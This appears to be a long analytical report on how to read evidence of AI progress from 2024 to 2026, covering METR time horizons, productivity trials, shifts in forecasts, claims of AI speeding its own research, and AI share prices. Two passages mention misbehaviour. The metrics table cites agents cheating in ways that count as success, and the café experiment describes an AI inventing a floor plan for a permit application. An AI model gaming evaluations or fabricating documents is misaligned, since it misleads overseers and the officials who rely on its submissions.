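To learn whether AI's performance on messy tasks is catching up with its performance on clean ones, researchers would need to give successive models the same messy tasks. Open-world evaluations rarely allow this, because each has its own task and rules for human help, and an agent that repeats one a year later may find the earlier answers online. Epoch gave six models 11 of its own work tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short articles, and concluded that they could not yet replace its staff. The test was useful, but a single result can't show whether models are getting better at this work.

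Companies' internal records come closest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents completed real research tasks without help:

| Human time the task would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks such records discredit the well-known charts. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he argues that the tasks AI can do in real research are far shorter than METR's figures suggest and that the gap is growing. He bases the second claim on OpenAI's horizon at the 80% success level, which grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on METR's trend predicted.

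The trend depends heavily on the success level chosen. A curve like METR's, drawn through the two figures for each month at the middle of each band, puts the 50% horizon at about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 15 minutes in October. That is a doubling every five months, close to METR's trend, so the gap at this level is roughly stable. The same curves put the 80% horizon at about 13 minutes in March and 16 minutes in October, which is barely any growth, so the gap at that level is widening fast.

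Two points are far too few to settle the matter, and the 80% figures are extrapolated to tasks much shorter than those in either band. OpenAI's researchers also chose which tasks to give the agents, so the success rate will understate progress if they hand over harder work as agents improve, and overstate it if they learn to choose tasks that suit agents. The records do support Naam's first claim, since a horizon of about two hours in October is far below the 16 hours or more that METR had measured for a model in the spring.

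### Felt speed and measured speed

Companies and commentators often rely on users' reports of their own productivity. Joel Becker, Nate Rush and colleagues at METR tested how accurate such reports are in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks from large software projects they had worked on for years. For each task, the researchers decided at random whether the developer could use AI tools.

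The developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterward they believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI. A task that would take a typical developer 100 minutes without AI would take 119 minutes with it, but the developer would believe it had taken 80.

The trial is good evidence that people can misjudge the effect of AI on their own speed. It is much weaker evidence about programmers in general, since these developers knew their projects unusually well and had strict standards that AI-written code often failed to meet. The 95% confidence interval for the increase in task time ran from 2% to 39%. The tools date from early 2025, so it would be a mistake to quote the result as a fact about AI in late 2026.

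METR began a larger trial in August 2025 and published early results in February 2026. Developers who had taken part in the first trial now finished about 18% sooner with AI, and new recruits about 4% sooner, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR thought the data unreliable, partly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, so they stayed out of the trial or withheld the tasks for which they most wanted it. This removed the tasks on which AI probably helps most, so the true gain may well have been larger. Some developers also ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure the time spent on each task.

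How much people value a tool doesn't measure how much it speeds up their work either. The median OpenAI researcher would have given up 30% of their team's computing power to keep the best coding agents for three months, but the developers in the 2025 trial also liked a tool that was slowing them down.

### Whether benchmarks measure anything real

Branford and Kraft raise a more fundamental problem, which is that reasoning can't be measured directly the way length can. A benchmark for "reasoning" needs a definition of reasoning and some evidence that its questions test it. They cite a review of 445 language-model benchmarks in which more than half had a contested definition or none, and slightly fewer than half came with no justification or evidence that they measured what they claimed to. Branford and Kraft conclude that many benchmarks are largely useless and that the companies profiting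 from high scores have good reason to overlook this.

The review gives good reason to doubt that a benchmark measures what its name suggests, but it doesn't show that the scores are meaningless. A test can track an ability even if its designers never wrote a justification. If scores mostly reflected each test's quirks, different measures of progress would have little reason to change pace at the same time. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several kinds of curve to early results on four measures and checked which best predicted later results. For three of them, the ECI, METR's time horizon (on a logarithmic scale) and an index of mathematics tests, the best fit was one straight line for reasoning models and a separate, shallower one for other models. All three measures sped up at about the time reasoning models appeared.

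The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers may not have trained their models for those conditions. It also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change of pace is hard to detect.

The three measures that agree are less independent than they look. All rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers, and developers use the same automatic checks to train their models. Their agreement is strong evidence that models have improved quickly at this kind of work, but it can't show that they have improved as quickly at everything else. OpenAI's records suggest that performance is uneven even within AI research, where agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the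 systems that run finished models.

| Measure | What it shows | How it can overstate progress | How it can understate progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single benchmark | Performance on one fixed set of tasks | Leaked questions, training tailored to the test, a harness built for one model | Saturation, faulty answers, obstacles unrelated to the skill |
| ECI | Overall position across 41 benchmarks | Inherits tailored training and a bias toward skills that are easy to score | Leaves out unreleased models and averages away strength in one subject |
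| METR's time horizon | Length of mostly technical task at a chosen success rate | Clean tasks, cheating that counts as success, human times from people new to the project | Few long tasks, honest ability hidden when cheating counts as failure |
| Open-world evaluation | What an agent can do in a real setting | Human help, published successes without the failures | Poor tools, too few attempts |
| Company records of real work | Success on tasks that staff actually assign | Staff choose tasks that suit agents, and the company checks itself | Staff assign harder tasks as agents improve |
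| Randomised trial | Effect of AI on the time people need | Participants may be unusually well suited to the tools | Keen users refuse to work without AI, and results arrive after the tools have changed |

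## The reversals of opinion from late 2024 to autumn 2026

Commentary on AI turned gloomy in November 2024, hopeful a month later, gloomy again in August 2025 and hopeful again by December. The ECI and METR's time horizon rose throughout. Most of these shifts had some new evidence behind them, but it usually supported a narrower claim than the one that spread.

### The scaling wall of November 2024

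Until 2024, developers improved language models mainly by using bigger models, more data and more computing power in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. *OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI* (Hu and Tong, 2024) quoted Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that the gains from this had plateaued. Three unnamed sources told Reuters that leading labs had met delays and disappointing results in trying to beat GPT-4.

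Sutskever gave no figures to support his statement. He had just founded a company to work on an alternative, which gave him a reason to call the old method exhausted. But he had also been one of the old method's earliest advocates, so his admission is stronger evidence than the same statement from a longtime critic would be.

The same article said the replacement was to let a model use more computing power while it answers, for instance by generating several solutions and choosing the best. Researchers call this inference scaling or test-time compute. OpenAI had released a preview of o1, its first model of this kind, two months earlier. The ECI record rose from 130 in June 2024 to 142.7 in December. The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder predicts a new AI age of discovery* noted that labs might well combine the two methods.

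The reports were therefore fair evidence that pre-training alone was bringing smaller gains, but it was already wrong to conclude that AI had stopped improving.

### o1, o3 and the optimism of early 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI announced o3, which beat earlier models by ten or more percentage points on some of the hardest mathematics, programming and science benchmarks. In January its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company was "now confident we know how to build AGI". Wiblin (2026) collected similar statements in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* for the 80,000 Hours podcast. Demis Hassabis thought AGI was probably three to five years away, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expected a "country of geniuses in a data centre" within two or three years.

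The jump in the ECI showed that the technical advance was real, but the most optimistic dates also depended on two untested assumptions.

One was that the gains would transfer. Developers train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a problem and the training strengthens whatever led to a right answer. This works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. Enthusiasts hoped the skill would carry over to work that a computer can't check. They had some reason to, because earlier training to follow instructions had carried over to almost everything users asked for.

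The other assumption was that jumps like o3's would keep coming. OpenAI had passed ARC-AGI-1, the visual puzzle test, by spending about $4,500 on computing for each question. Because of that expense, the demonstration showed much better performance than customers could soon buy, though a year later the same performance cost $11 a question.

### DeepSeek's R1

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with a popular app that displayed its reasoning. According to Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, many commentators concluded that China had caught up, and technology shares lost about a trillion dollars.

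In *GPT-5*, a post from his AI newsletter that August, Zvi called R1 a good model but substantially behind the best. He blamed the overreaction on lucky timing, the novelty of the app and a widely repeated $6 million training cost that he thought was misleading. He offered no test scores for R1 in that post, but later events fit his view better than the panic. By August DeepSeek still had no successor to R1. It had tried to train one on Chinese chips, reportedly with official encouragement, and had gone back to Nvidia's.

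R1 did show that another company could follow OpenAI's new method within months, which matters for who will have powerful AI and what it will cost. But it is weak evidence of how fast the best models are improving, since a follower can narrow the gap whether the leader is improving quickly or has slowed down.

### *AI 2027*

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and then improves itself rapidly. It reached a huge audience, but a scenario is an argument about the future, and its popularity was not evidence that it would come true. The main new measurement that spring was METR's finding that time horizons had been doubling about every seven months.

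Wiblin points out that the authors themselves expected a superhuman programmer about a year and a half later than in their story. A sensible story can be set earlier than its author's central estimate. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 20% chance of happening in 2027, 18% in 2028, 14% in 2029 and a smaller chance in each later year. The most likely year is 2027, but the cumulative chance doesn't reach 50% until late 2029.

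Models have since improved faster than METR's original trend but more slowly than in the scenario. According to Naam, its authors' chart showed that by late 2026 AI would complete tasks that take people months. The benchmark-based estimate that he compares with OpenAI's records is roughly nine hours at an 80% success rate. The evidence in early 2025 justified taking 2027 seriously as a possibility, but readers who treated it as the expected date were more optimistic than the scenario's authors.

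### GPT-5

Altman promoted GPT-5 in August 2025 with a picture from a *Star Wars* film and compared using it to talking with an expert who has a PhD. But thousands of users petitioned OpenAI to bring back an older model. New Scientist reported that progress seemed to be slowing, and the Financial Times asked whether AI was "hitting a wall". Futurism ran Wilkins's *Scientists Are Getting Seriously Worried That We've Already Hit Peak AI*, which relied on a remark by the psychologist Gary Marcus.

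Marcus made a broader case in his own *GPT-5*. He found the new model barely better than xAI's Grok 4, released the month before, and worse than it on one test of abstract reasoning. It still broke the rules of chess, mislabelled the parts of objects in pictures and made things up. He linked these failures to a study from Arizona State University in which models' step-by-step reasoning broke down on problems unlike their training data. He concluded that "pure scaling" would not lead to AGI and that developers should combine neural networks with explicit symbolic models of the world.

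In *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, Newport offered a more specific explanation. Larger pre-training runs had produced the leaps to GPT-3 and GPT-4. When larger runs began to bring smaller improvements, companies turned to post-training, which refines an existing model for particular kinds of task. Newport compared pre-training to building a car and post-training to souping it up. He expected better products from post-training, but no more large leaps.

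GPT-5 probably wasn't a larger pre-trained model, so it was a poor test of whether one would be much better. Wildeford, in another post, *GPT-5*, inferred from the model's speed that OpenAI had built it on a fairly small base. He also calculated that the computing power for a model ten times the scale of OpenAI's largest would not be available until around the end of the year. Still, he thought OpenAI might have avoided a larger base because it was no longer worthwhile, which would give Newport's view some support.

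Much of the disappointment with GPT-5 came from an unequal comparison. GPT-4 had looked impressive beside a model almost three years older, while reviewers compared GPT-5 with rivals a few weeks or months old. Old benchmarks also left little room for large gains in score. On HumanEval, a programming test, GPT-3 scored 0%, GPT-4 67% and GPT-5 93.4%. GPT-5 gained far fewer percentage points than GPT-4 had, but it cut the failure rate by four-fifths, compared with two-thirds for GPT-4.

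METR's time horizon avoids that ceiling. Using METR's figures at the time, Obsolete calculated that the horizon grew 33-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 27-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and described this as a possible relative slowdown. The second interval was shorter, however, so growth per month was slightly faster:

| Step | Time between releases | 50% time horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
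| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 34 months | 9 seconds to 5 minutes | 6.7 months |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 29 months | 5 minutes to 2 hours 17 minutes | 6.1 months |

Wildeford had predicted a horizon of 2 hours 54 minutes for GPT-5, with a 90% interval from 1.4 to 4.4 hours. The result was close enough that he left his median date for AGI at 2033. But he thought the result was strong evidence against the hypothesis that companies could scale up reinforcement learning quickly enough to produce extremely fast progress.

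Ryan Greenblatt gave that hypothesis more weight beforehand, so he changed his mind more. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he lowered his probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%. METR's horizon had been doubling every 135 days in 2025, faster than its historical 210, but he had thought horizons of eight hours were plausible by then. In the odds form of Bayes' rule, his first change implies a likelihood ratio of about 0.53, which means he treated the year's evidence as roughly half as probable if automation was coming by the start of 2029 as if it wasn't.

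Neither man was inconsistent, because the same result can give one person reason to lengthen a timeline and another reason to leave it alone, depending on what each expected. Greenblatt next expected the horizon to double every 170 days, which has so far proved too slow. At that rate, the horizon would have been about seven and a half hours by February 2026, when METR measured about twelve.

Zvi called the episode a "reverse DeepSeek moment", in which GPT-5 looked worse than it was because of the same kinds of accident that had made R1 look better. The software that chose between GPT-5's fast and slow versions was faulty at launch, and many people judged the whole release by the fast version. OpenAI had already released its biggest recent advances as o1 and o3. Some reporting also added to the bad impression. The Financial Times at first printed only half of a comment by Miles Brundage, formerly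 of OpenAI, omitting his statement that AI was still advancing very rapidly.

Marcus was right that GPT-5 was an incremental step over its newest rivals and that it still made old kinds of error. Those errors are a good reason to doubt that a model can work unsupervised, but they are much weaker evidence that progress had slowed, because earlier models made the same errors more often while scores were rising.

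### Why timelines lengthened in late 2025

Better reasons for caution emerged in the months around GPT-5's release. Wiblin describes three in his January 2026 retrospective, and each challenged an assumption behind the spring's optimism.

Models trained to reason on checkable problems had become much better at mathematics, logic and code, but this had not transferred well to other tasks, and they still couldn't reliably book a flight or organise an event. A senior employee of an AI company told Wiblin that he had lengthened his timeline as a result, because easy transfer had been one plausible route to very rapid progress.

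Longer thinking was also expensive, because a developer pays for training once but for thinking every time somebody asks a question. Drawing mainly on analyses by the philosopher Toby Ord, Wiblin reported that more than two-thirds of the improvement in reasoning models came from extra thinking time. Companies could afford to go from almost no thinking to a minute of it, but going from one minute to a hundred for ordinary questions would take more chips than the world has. If most of the gain came from a step that companies could take only once, progress in 2026 should have been slower.

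The third reason was that reinforcement learning is an inefficient way to train. Ord estimated that it might use computing power only one-millionth as efficiently as pre-training. A model gets a correction for every word it predicts in pre-training, but in reinforcement learning it may write hundreds of pages and then learn only whether the final answer was right. A yes-or-no result carries at most one bit of information. If the model succeeds 1% of the time, each result carries about 0.08 bits on average, and most of the computing power goes into failed attempts. Ord's estimate is very rough because companies publish few figures, but the inefficiency is real.

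Older worries also attracted more attention. Models don't keep learning on the job as a new employee does, and much of AI research isn't programming. During 2025, Metaculus's median date for AGI slipped by more than two years.

Wiblin doubted his own explanation even as he gave it. Companies had already scaled up pre-training, then training on human feedback, then reasoning, and each time one method began to yield smaller gains, they had found another. The arguments of late 2025 were good evidence that two particular methods would become harder to scale, but not that researchers had run out of methods.

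### Two revisions by AI Futures

Forecasters revise their dates when they correct their models and when they get new data, and the *AI 2027* group has done both. In December 2025 it corrected its model, which had left out that AI research gets harder as people use up the easier discoveries, so some of the help from AI only keeps progress going at its old rate. Including this moved the forecast one to two years later. In April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead published another update, which included new data. They estimated that METR's time horizon doubles every 4 to 4.5 months, a pace that makes forecasts earlier if nothing else changes.

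An invented forecast separates the two effects. Suppose the horizon must double six more times before AI can do some job, and each doubling takes seven months. The forecaster also assumes that AI will help enough to halve the time for the last three:

| Version | First three doublings | Last three doublings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 21 months | 10.5 months | 31.5 months |
| Corrected, because harder research cancels AI's help | 21 months | 21 months | 42 months |
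| Corrected, with new data showing a four-month doubling time | 12 months | 12 months | 24 months |

The forecaster's first change required no news about AI. It should move only people whose own estimates contained the same mistake, while the new data should affect everyone who relies on the trend. Somebody who saw only the totals might miss this difference and think that the forecaster was following the mood, first pessimistic and then optimistic.

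Publishing reasons lets readers make this distinction, but it doesn't remove every bias. When everyone else has become pessimistic, a forecaster may look harder for mistakes that made a forecast too optimistic. Correcting a real mistake still improves the forecast, whatever prompted the search.

### Karpathy and the coding agents

In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and said it would take another decade to make them work. Two months later he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer and that someone had handed his profession a "powerful alien tool". Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, uses Karpathy's reversal to illustrate a much wider change. Over December, tens of thousands of programmers tried Anthropic's new model Claude Opus 4.5 with Claude Code, the company's coding agent software. Many reported that they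 could finally let it work on a substantial project unsupervised.

The usual measures showed no comparable jump. METR's time horizon grew by half in the three and a half months between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, no faster than the old trend. The ECI record rose about five points between August and December, also on trend.

A steady improvement can still make a tool suddenly worth using. Suppose a project has 50 steps and fails if any step goes wrong. An agent that gets each step right 97% of the time finishes 22% of such projects, while one that manages 99% finishes 61%. A programmer would need five hours to do the project alone. Giving it to the agent takes two hours of instructions and checking, plus the full five hours if the agent fails. The programmer therefore spends an average of 5.9 hours with the first agent, which is slower than working alone, and about 4 hours with the second.

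Karpathy and the other programmers could therefore be right to change their habits within weeks. Their reports were good evidence that agents had crossed a threshold in programming, though METR's trial earlier that year had shown how badly developers can misjudge their own speed. The reports were weak evidence that progress in general had sped up, and they gave no new reason to hope that gains in programming would transfer easily to other work, since companies had trained their models specifically for long programming tasks.

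### The dispute over thinking time

Wiblin recorded his explanation of the pessimism on 29 January 2026, after the mood had turned, and later said it might be the worst-timed thing he had ever published. In his second retrospective, recorded in July, he also withdrew part of its argument, a warning that AI's gains required so much thinking time that an agent could end up costing more than a person.

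He changed his mind after Redwood Research analysed METR's tasks and found that the cost of completing one successfully with AI had stayed at about 3% of the cost of paying a person. Models were writing hundreds or thousands of times more reasoning than a few years earlier, but mainly because they were doing longer tasks, which also cost more when people do them. If a person charges $100 for a one-hour task and $800 for an eight-hour one, AI at 3% costs $3 and $24, so the AI bill grows eightfold while AI stays just as competitive. The price of each token had also fallen somewhat.

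This weakens the claim that AI was becoming unaffordable. It doesn't disprove Ord's estimate that much of the improvement came from longer thinking, because a method can account for most of a gain and still be cheap. At 3% of human cost, a company could let a model think roughly thirty times longer before it cost as much as a person. However, the benefit would shrink as thinking time grew, and the company could make that thirtyfold increase only once.

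Wiblin cautioned that this was one analysis of one benchmark. METR's tasks are also unusually clean, and failures on messier work can cost much more than the computing power. His other reasons for caution, chiefly weak transfer, don't depend on the cost of thinking.

### Claims in 2026 that AI is building AI

The most important claim of 2026 has been that AI now speeds up its own development. If AI could eventually carry out that development without people, each model would build a better successor, a process called recursive self-improvement. Anthropic reported that by May Claude was writing 80% of the code the company merged into its products and systems, and that each employee was producing eight times as much code as eighteen months earlier.

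Wiblin thought these figures impressive but narrow. Programming is only part of AI research, and extra code becomes less useful when researchers are waiting for computing power to run experiments. An AI researcher told him that work that took a year of a PhD a decade earlier would now take an afternoon, but that the overall pace of progress had stayed roughly constant because the problems had become harder.

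Another Anthropic result shows how much the choice of cases can matter. Its model Mythos suggested a better research direction than Anthropic's staff 64% of the time in cases chosen because the staff had gone wrong. Where the staff thought they had chosen well, AI proposed something better only 20% of the time. AI also judged which direction was better.

Mythos set off another scare when it made six months' progress in three on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. Two months later, its successor returned to the old rate of progress. Wiblin suspected that Mythos had jumped ahead because Anthropic had pre-trained a much larger model, rumoured to be about five times the size of the last. If so, larger pre-training runs were still improving models, which counts against the strongest versions of the claim that scaling had hit a wall. He added that two data points were too few to tell whether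 progress had permanently sped up.

In November METR published a more thorough assessment, after eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR had scores for every model Anthropic had built, including three better than any the public had seen. METR estimated that progress had been about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3, and that AI's help accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

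Those figures imply that Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI's help, and that AI made its research about 1.6 times as fast. Anthropic had said it would take extra precautions once AI let it make two years' progress in one. METR's central estimate is below that threshold, but the top of its range would be above it.

Outsiders can't check the 80% figure, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most persuasive. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) also points out that Anthropic commissioned the assessment and was about to sell shares to the public. That is a reason to give less weight to what the company chose to release, but it doesn't show that METR's judgement was wrong.

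Naam notes that some of Anthropic's speed-up came instead from catching up with other companies. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that higher spending and other inputs appeared to explain much of the acceleration. METR was confident that more computing power for training was not the cause, according to Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare*. Both findings may be right, since money also buys staff, data and computing power for experiments. METR also found that AI could not yet contribute very significantly to the main stages of training entirely by itself.

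The evidence from 2026 is less encouraging for messy work than for well-defined tasks. OpenAI's GDPval benchmark consists of well-defined tasks from 44 professions. The best models beat human professionals about 40% of the time in September 2025. By July 2026, graders preferred the human's answer to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time, though these later graders were AI models. But when Andon Labs, the company behind Vending-Bench, let AI manage a real café in Stockholm, the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. The AI hired staff and arranged an electricity supply, but it also invented a floor plan for a permit application and ordered 120 eggs although the café had no way to cook them.

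Wiblin shortened his own timelines by about a year in July. He considered fully automated AI research imaginable in 2027 and plausible in 2028, but still saw a very real chance that it would take until the mid-2030s. Much depends on two questions that neither his evidence nor METR's resolves: whether training on checkable tasks improves performance on messy ones, and how far a shortage of computing power would hold back a company with plenty of AI researchers.

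### The latest news on capability

The three leading American developers all released major models between 9 and 18 November 2026, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). In *AI #197*, Zvi judged one of these, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, smarter than its predecessor but worse in many practical ways, and he kept using an older Claude model for most of his work. This is one experienced user's opinion, and it is more about a product than about the pace of research.

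Zvi reported in *AI #196* that Levent Alpoge and Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Anthropic had cut it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. A computer check makes a hidden mistake unlikely if the formal statement matches the original problem, but a newsletter's report can't replace examination by mathematicians. In July Wiblin had been surprised that AI had not achieved more in mathematics. If the proof holds up, that judgement was out of date within five months. The proof would be very strong evidence of AI's ability in a subject where computers can check the work, but much weaker evidence of its ability at tasks such as running a café.

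The UK's AI Security Institute wrote in its *Technical primer* on 30 November that people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue, and that progress could slow down as well as speed up. AI companies' shares had fallen sharply by then, so investors were gloomy in the same month that researchers were announcing some of their most impressive results.

OpenAI has also begun to publish perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text and bears directly on the argument of November 2024. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens, so lower is better. A public record of perplexity across successive pre-trained models would let outsiders see whether pre-training is still improving, instead of relying on anonymous sources.

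| Swing | What many people concluded | New evidence | What the measures did | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall, November 2024 | AI had stopped improving | Insiders' accounts of weak gains from pre-training | ECI record rose nearly 13 points between June and December | Smaller returns from one method |
| o1 and o3, winter 2024–25 | AGI within two to five years | Large gains on checkable problems | ECI jumped, then rose about twice as fast as before | Faster progress in mathematics and programming, but not the dates |
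| DeepSeek, January 2025 | China had caught up | A good reasoning model from a new rival | The trend among the best models continued | A faster follower, with little bearing on overall pace |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | AI would take over AI research in 2027 | METR's first time horizons, plus argument | Horizons grew faster than METR's first trend but slower than the scenario | 2027 as a possibility, not the expected date |
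| GPT-5, August 2025 | Progress was ending | Small gains over recent rivals, persistent errors | ECI and time horizon close to trend | Somewhat longer timelines for people who had expected a leap |
| Technical pessimism, late 2025 | Progress would slow in 2026 | Weak transfer, costly thinking, inefficient training | Both measures kept rising | Caution about messy work; the cost argument has since weakened |
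| Coding agents, December 2025 | AI had suddenly leapt ahead | Programmers' experience with Claude Opus 4.5 | No jump beyond the trend | A threshold of usefulness in programming |
| AI building AI, 2026 | Recursive self-improvement was close | Anthropic's figures and METR's assessment | Anthropic's internal index rose about 1.9 times as fast; ECI reached the top of its expected range in November | A probable speed-up at one company, with its cause and duration still in dispute |

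## What share prices and spending say about the technology

A share is a claim on part of a company's future profits, so its price depends on much more than how good the company's technology is. A buyer has to estimate what the products will be able to do, how many customers will pay for them, how much business competitors will take, what will be left after costs, and how much money the company must raise. The buyer also values later profits less, because a dollar received today could earn interest.

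### How a price can halve while the technology improves

If a company's profit grows at a steady rate *g* and investors require a yearly return *r* that is higher than *g*, then:

> value of the company = next year's profit / (*r* − *g*)

Take an invented company that sells a coding agent. Investors expect revenue of $10 billion next year, a 30% profit margin and growth of 4% a year, and they require a return of 10%. The profit is $3 billion, so the company is worth 3/0.06, or $50 billion. Over the next few months, the agent's test scores and sales rise exactly as forecast. But two rivals release equally good agents, and investors now expect a price war to cut the margin to 15%:

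| | Expected revenue | Margin | Required return | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original forecast | $10 billion | 30% | 10% | $50 billion |
| Capability as forecast, more competition | $10 billion | 15% | 10% | $25 billion |
| Capability as forecast, higher interest rates | $10 billion | 30% | 12% | $37.5 billion |
| Capability better than forecast, more competition | $12 billion | 15% | 10% | $30 billion |

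In the last row, a better agent brings in 20% more revenue, but the company is worth 40% less. Share prices can mislead optimists too. If both rivals went bankrupt and the margin recovered to 30%, the company's value would double without any improvement in the agent.

### The retreat of autumn 2026

In the month to 23 October, the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index of chip companies fell 14%, and CoreWeave, the largest listed specialist in AI cloud computing, lost more than 38%. *The AI frenzy gets a reality check* (2026), an opinion article in The Business Times, attributed the falls to growing doubt that AI revenue could catch up with spending, rather than to any single piece of bad news.

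The falls in November had clearer causes. On 5 November, just after the American midterm elections, the chip index dropped more than 8% as investors worried that newly elected politicians would restrict data-centre construction, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tech Stocks Give Back Post-Election Gains as Chipmakers Fall* (2026).

A week later Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive over personal conduct that had also raised national-security concerns. The Korea Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in big blow to AI boom* (2026) reported that Nvidia's shares fell more than 12% in early trading, while shares in its rivals AMD and Broadcom rose 2% and 5%. News that AI models had stopped improving would probably have lowered all three share prices.

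On 17 November Nvidia reported revenue about $7 billion above the $108.7 billion that analysts had expected. It forecast revenue of $130 billion for the next quarter, but a drop in gross margin from 74.8% to between 71% and 72%, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026). Revenue would then grow 12%, but gross profit would grow only about 7% at the middle of that margin range.

Anthropic listed its shares two days later. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), an NPR report that discloses Anthropic's financial support for NPR, gives an offer price of $83, which valued the company at around $1.5 trillion. Trading opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17. With the same number of shares, those prices imply valuations of about $2 trillion and $1.76 trillion. The company's estimated value rose by about half a trillion dollars and then fell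 by about half that much, though nobody had learned anything new about what Claude could do.

The selling resumed in December. Choe (2026) reports in *Sharp drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks* that falls in AI shares on the 4th wiped out the American market's gain for the week. Two days earlier, the yield on ten-year US government bonds had passed 5%, which makes shares less attractive by comparison. NDTV Profit's *US Stock Market Today* noted that Nvidia fell 7% that morning after a report that it would file its quarterly accounts late.

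One piece of December news did concern a model. Dow Jones' *MÄRKTE USA/Abgaben erwartet* relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI was behind its internal revenue target for the fourth quarter, largely because of the disappointing debut of GPT-6.2. But the Journal reported that OpenAI's trouble began at the end of September, and GPT-6.2 came out in November, so the model can't explain the first weeks of that trouble. A weak product from one developer is also poor evidence about the best models, since Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had just reached a record 174 on the ECI.

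### What the fund managers said

Bank of America surveyed fund managers between 6 and 12 November, just after the post-election fall and during the Nvidia scandal. Michael Hartnett, the bank's strategist, wrote, "Euphoria on boom & AI over." The share of managers who held more technology stock than their benchmark index, minus the share who held less, dropped from 37% in October to 12%, the steepest monthly fall since June 2006, according to Mint. A record net 38% thought companies were overinvesting.

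Globes, an Israeli business newspaper, also reports that the share of managers who expected at least one of the largest cloud companies to announce a spending cut within six months rose from 30% to 52%. Asked about the biggest risk to markets, 34% named an AI bubble and 31% a credit crisis involving those cloud companies. But only 3% expected a recession, and managers who held more technology stock than the index still outnumbered those who held less. Globes suggests that the survey may show discomfort with the technology's price and the scale of investment more than a loss of faith in the technology. The reported questions support this, because they were about prices, spending and the economy, not what AI models could do.

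The 169 respondents to the global questions were hardly independent either, since they had all just watched the same prices fall. Hartnett advised against buying yet because past surveys showed the best time to buy came when managers were even gloomier.

### AI revenue against capital spending

The managers were worried about a real gap between capital spending and AI revenue. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta are on course to spend about $700 billion in 2026, mostly on data centres and chips, and close to $1 trillion in 2027, according to The Business Times. Microsoft and Amazon, the only two that disclose AI revenue, together earn $60 billion to $70 billion a year from it, compared with combined capital spending of about $400 billion in 2026.

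These two figures aren't directly comparable, because a data centre earns money for several years. The article estimates that an AI chip may stay profitable for two to five years. Spread over five years, the two companies' $400 billion comes to $80 billion a year, and over two years it comes to $200 billion. Current AI revenue covers neither amount, even before electricity and staff. If revenue doubled, it would cover the $80 billion but not the $200 billion. The calculation overstates the yearly cost of AI in some respects, since buildings outlast chips and some of the spending isn't for AI, but it leaves out equipment from earlier years that the companies are still paying for.

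Sales at AI developers have grown extremely fast. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier. It earned $16.3 billion of that in the first half, so the third quarter brought in more than the previous two combined. The Business Times article claims that adoption stops and starts, citing a July 2025 MIT report on failed AI projects, but Anthropic's figures are newer and show no pause, at least at that company.

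Anthropic's profits are harder to judge. WGCU reports an adjusted operating income of $1.6 billion for the first half of 2026 and a loss of $1.8 billion for the same period of 2025. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*, puts the loss for all of 2025 at $42 billion. Adjusted figures leave out some costs, so both accounts may be accurate, but a writer could make the company look healthy by citing only the 2026 income or hopeless by citing only the $42 billion loss. *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also committed to nearly $900 billion of computing. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's pace.

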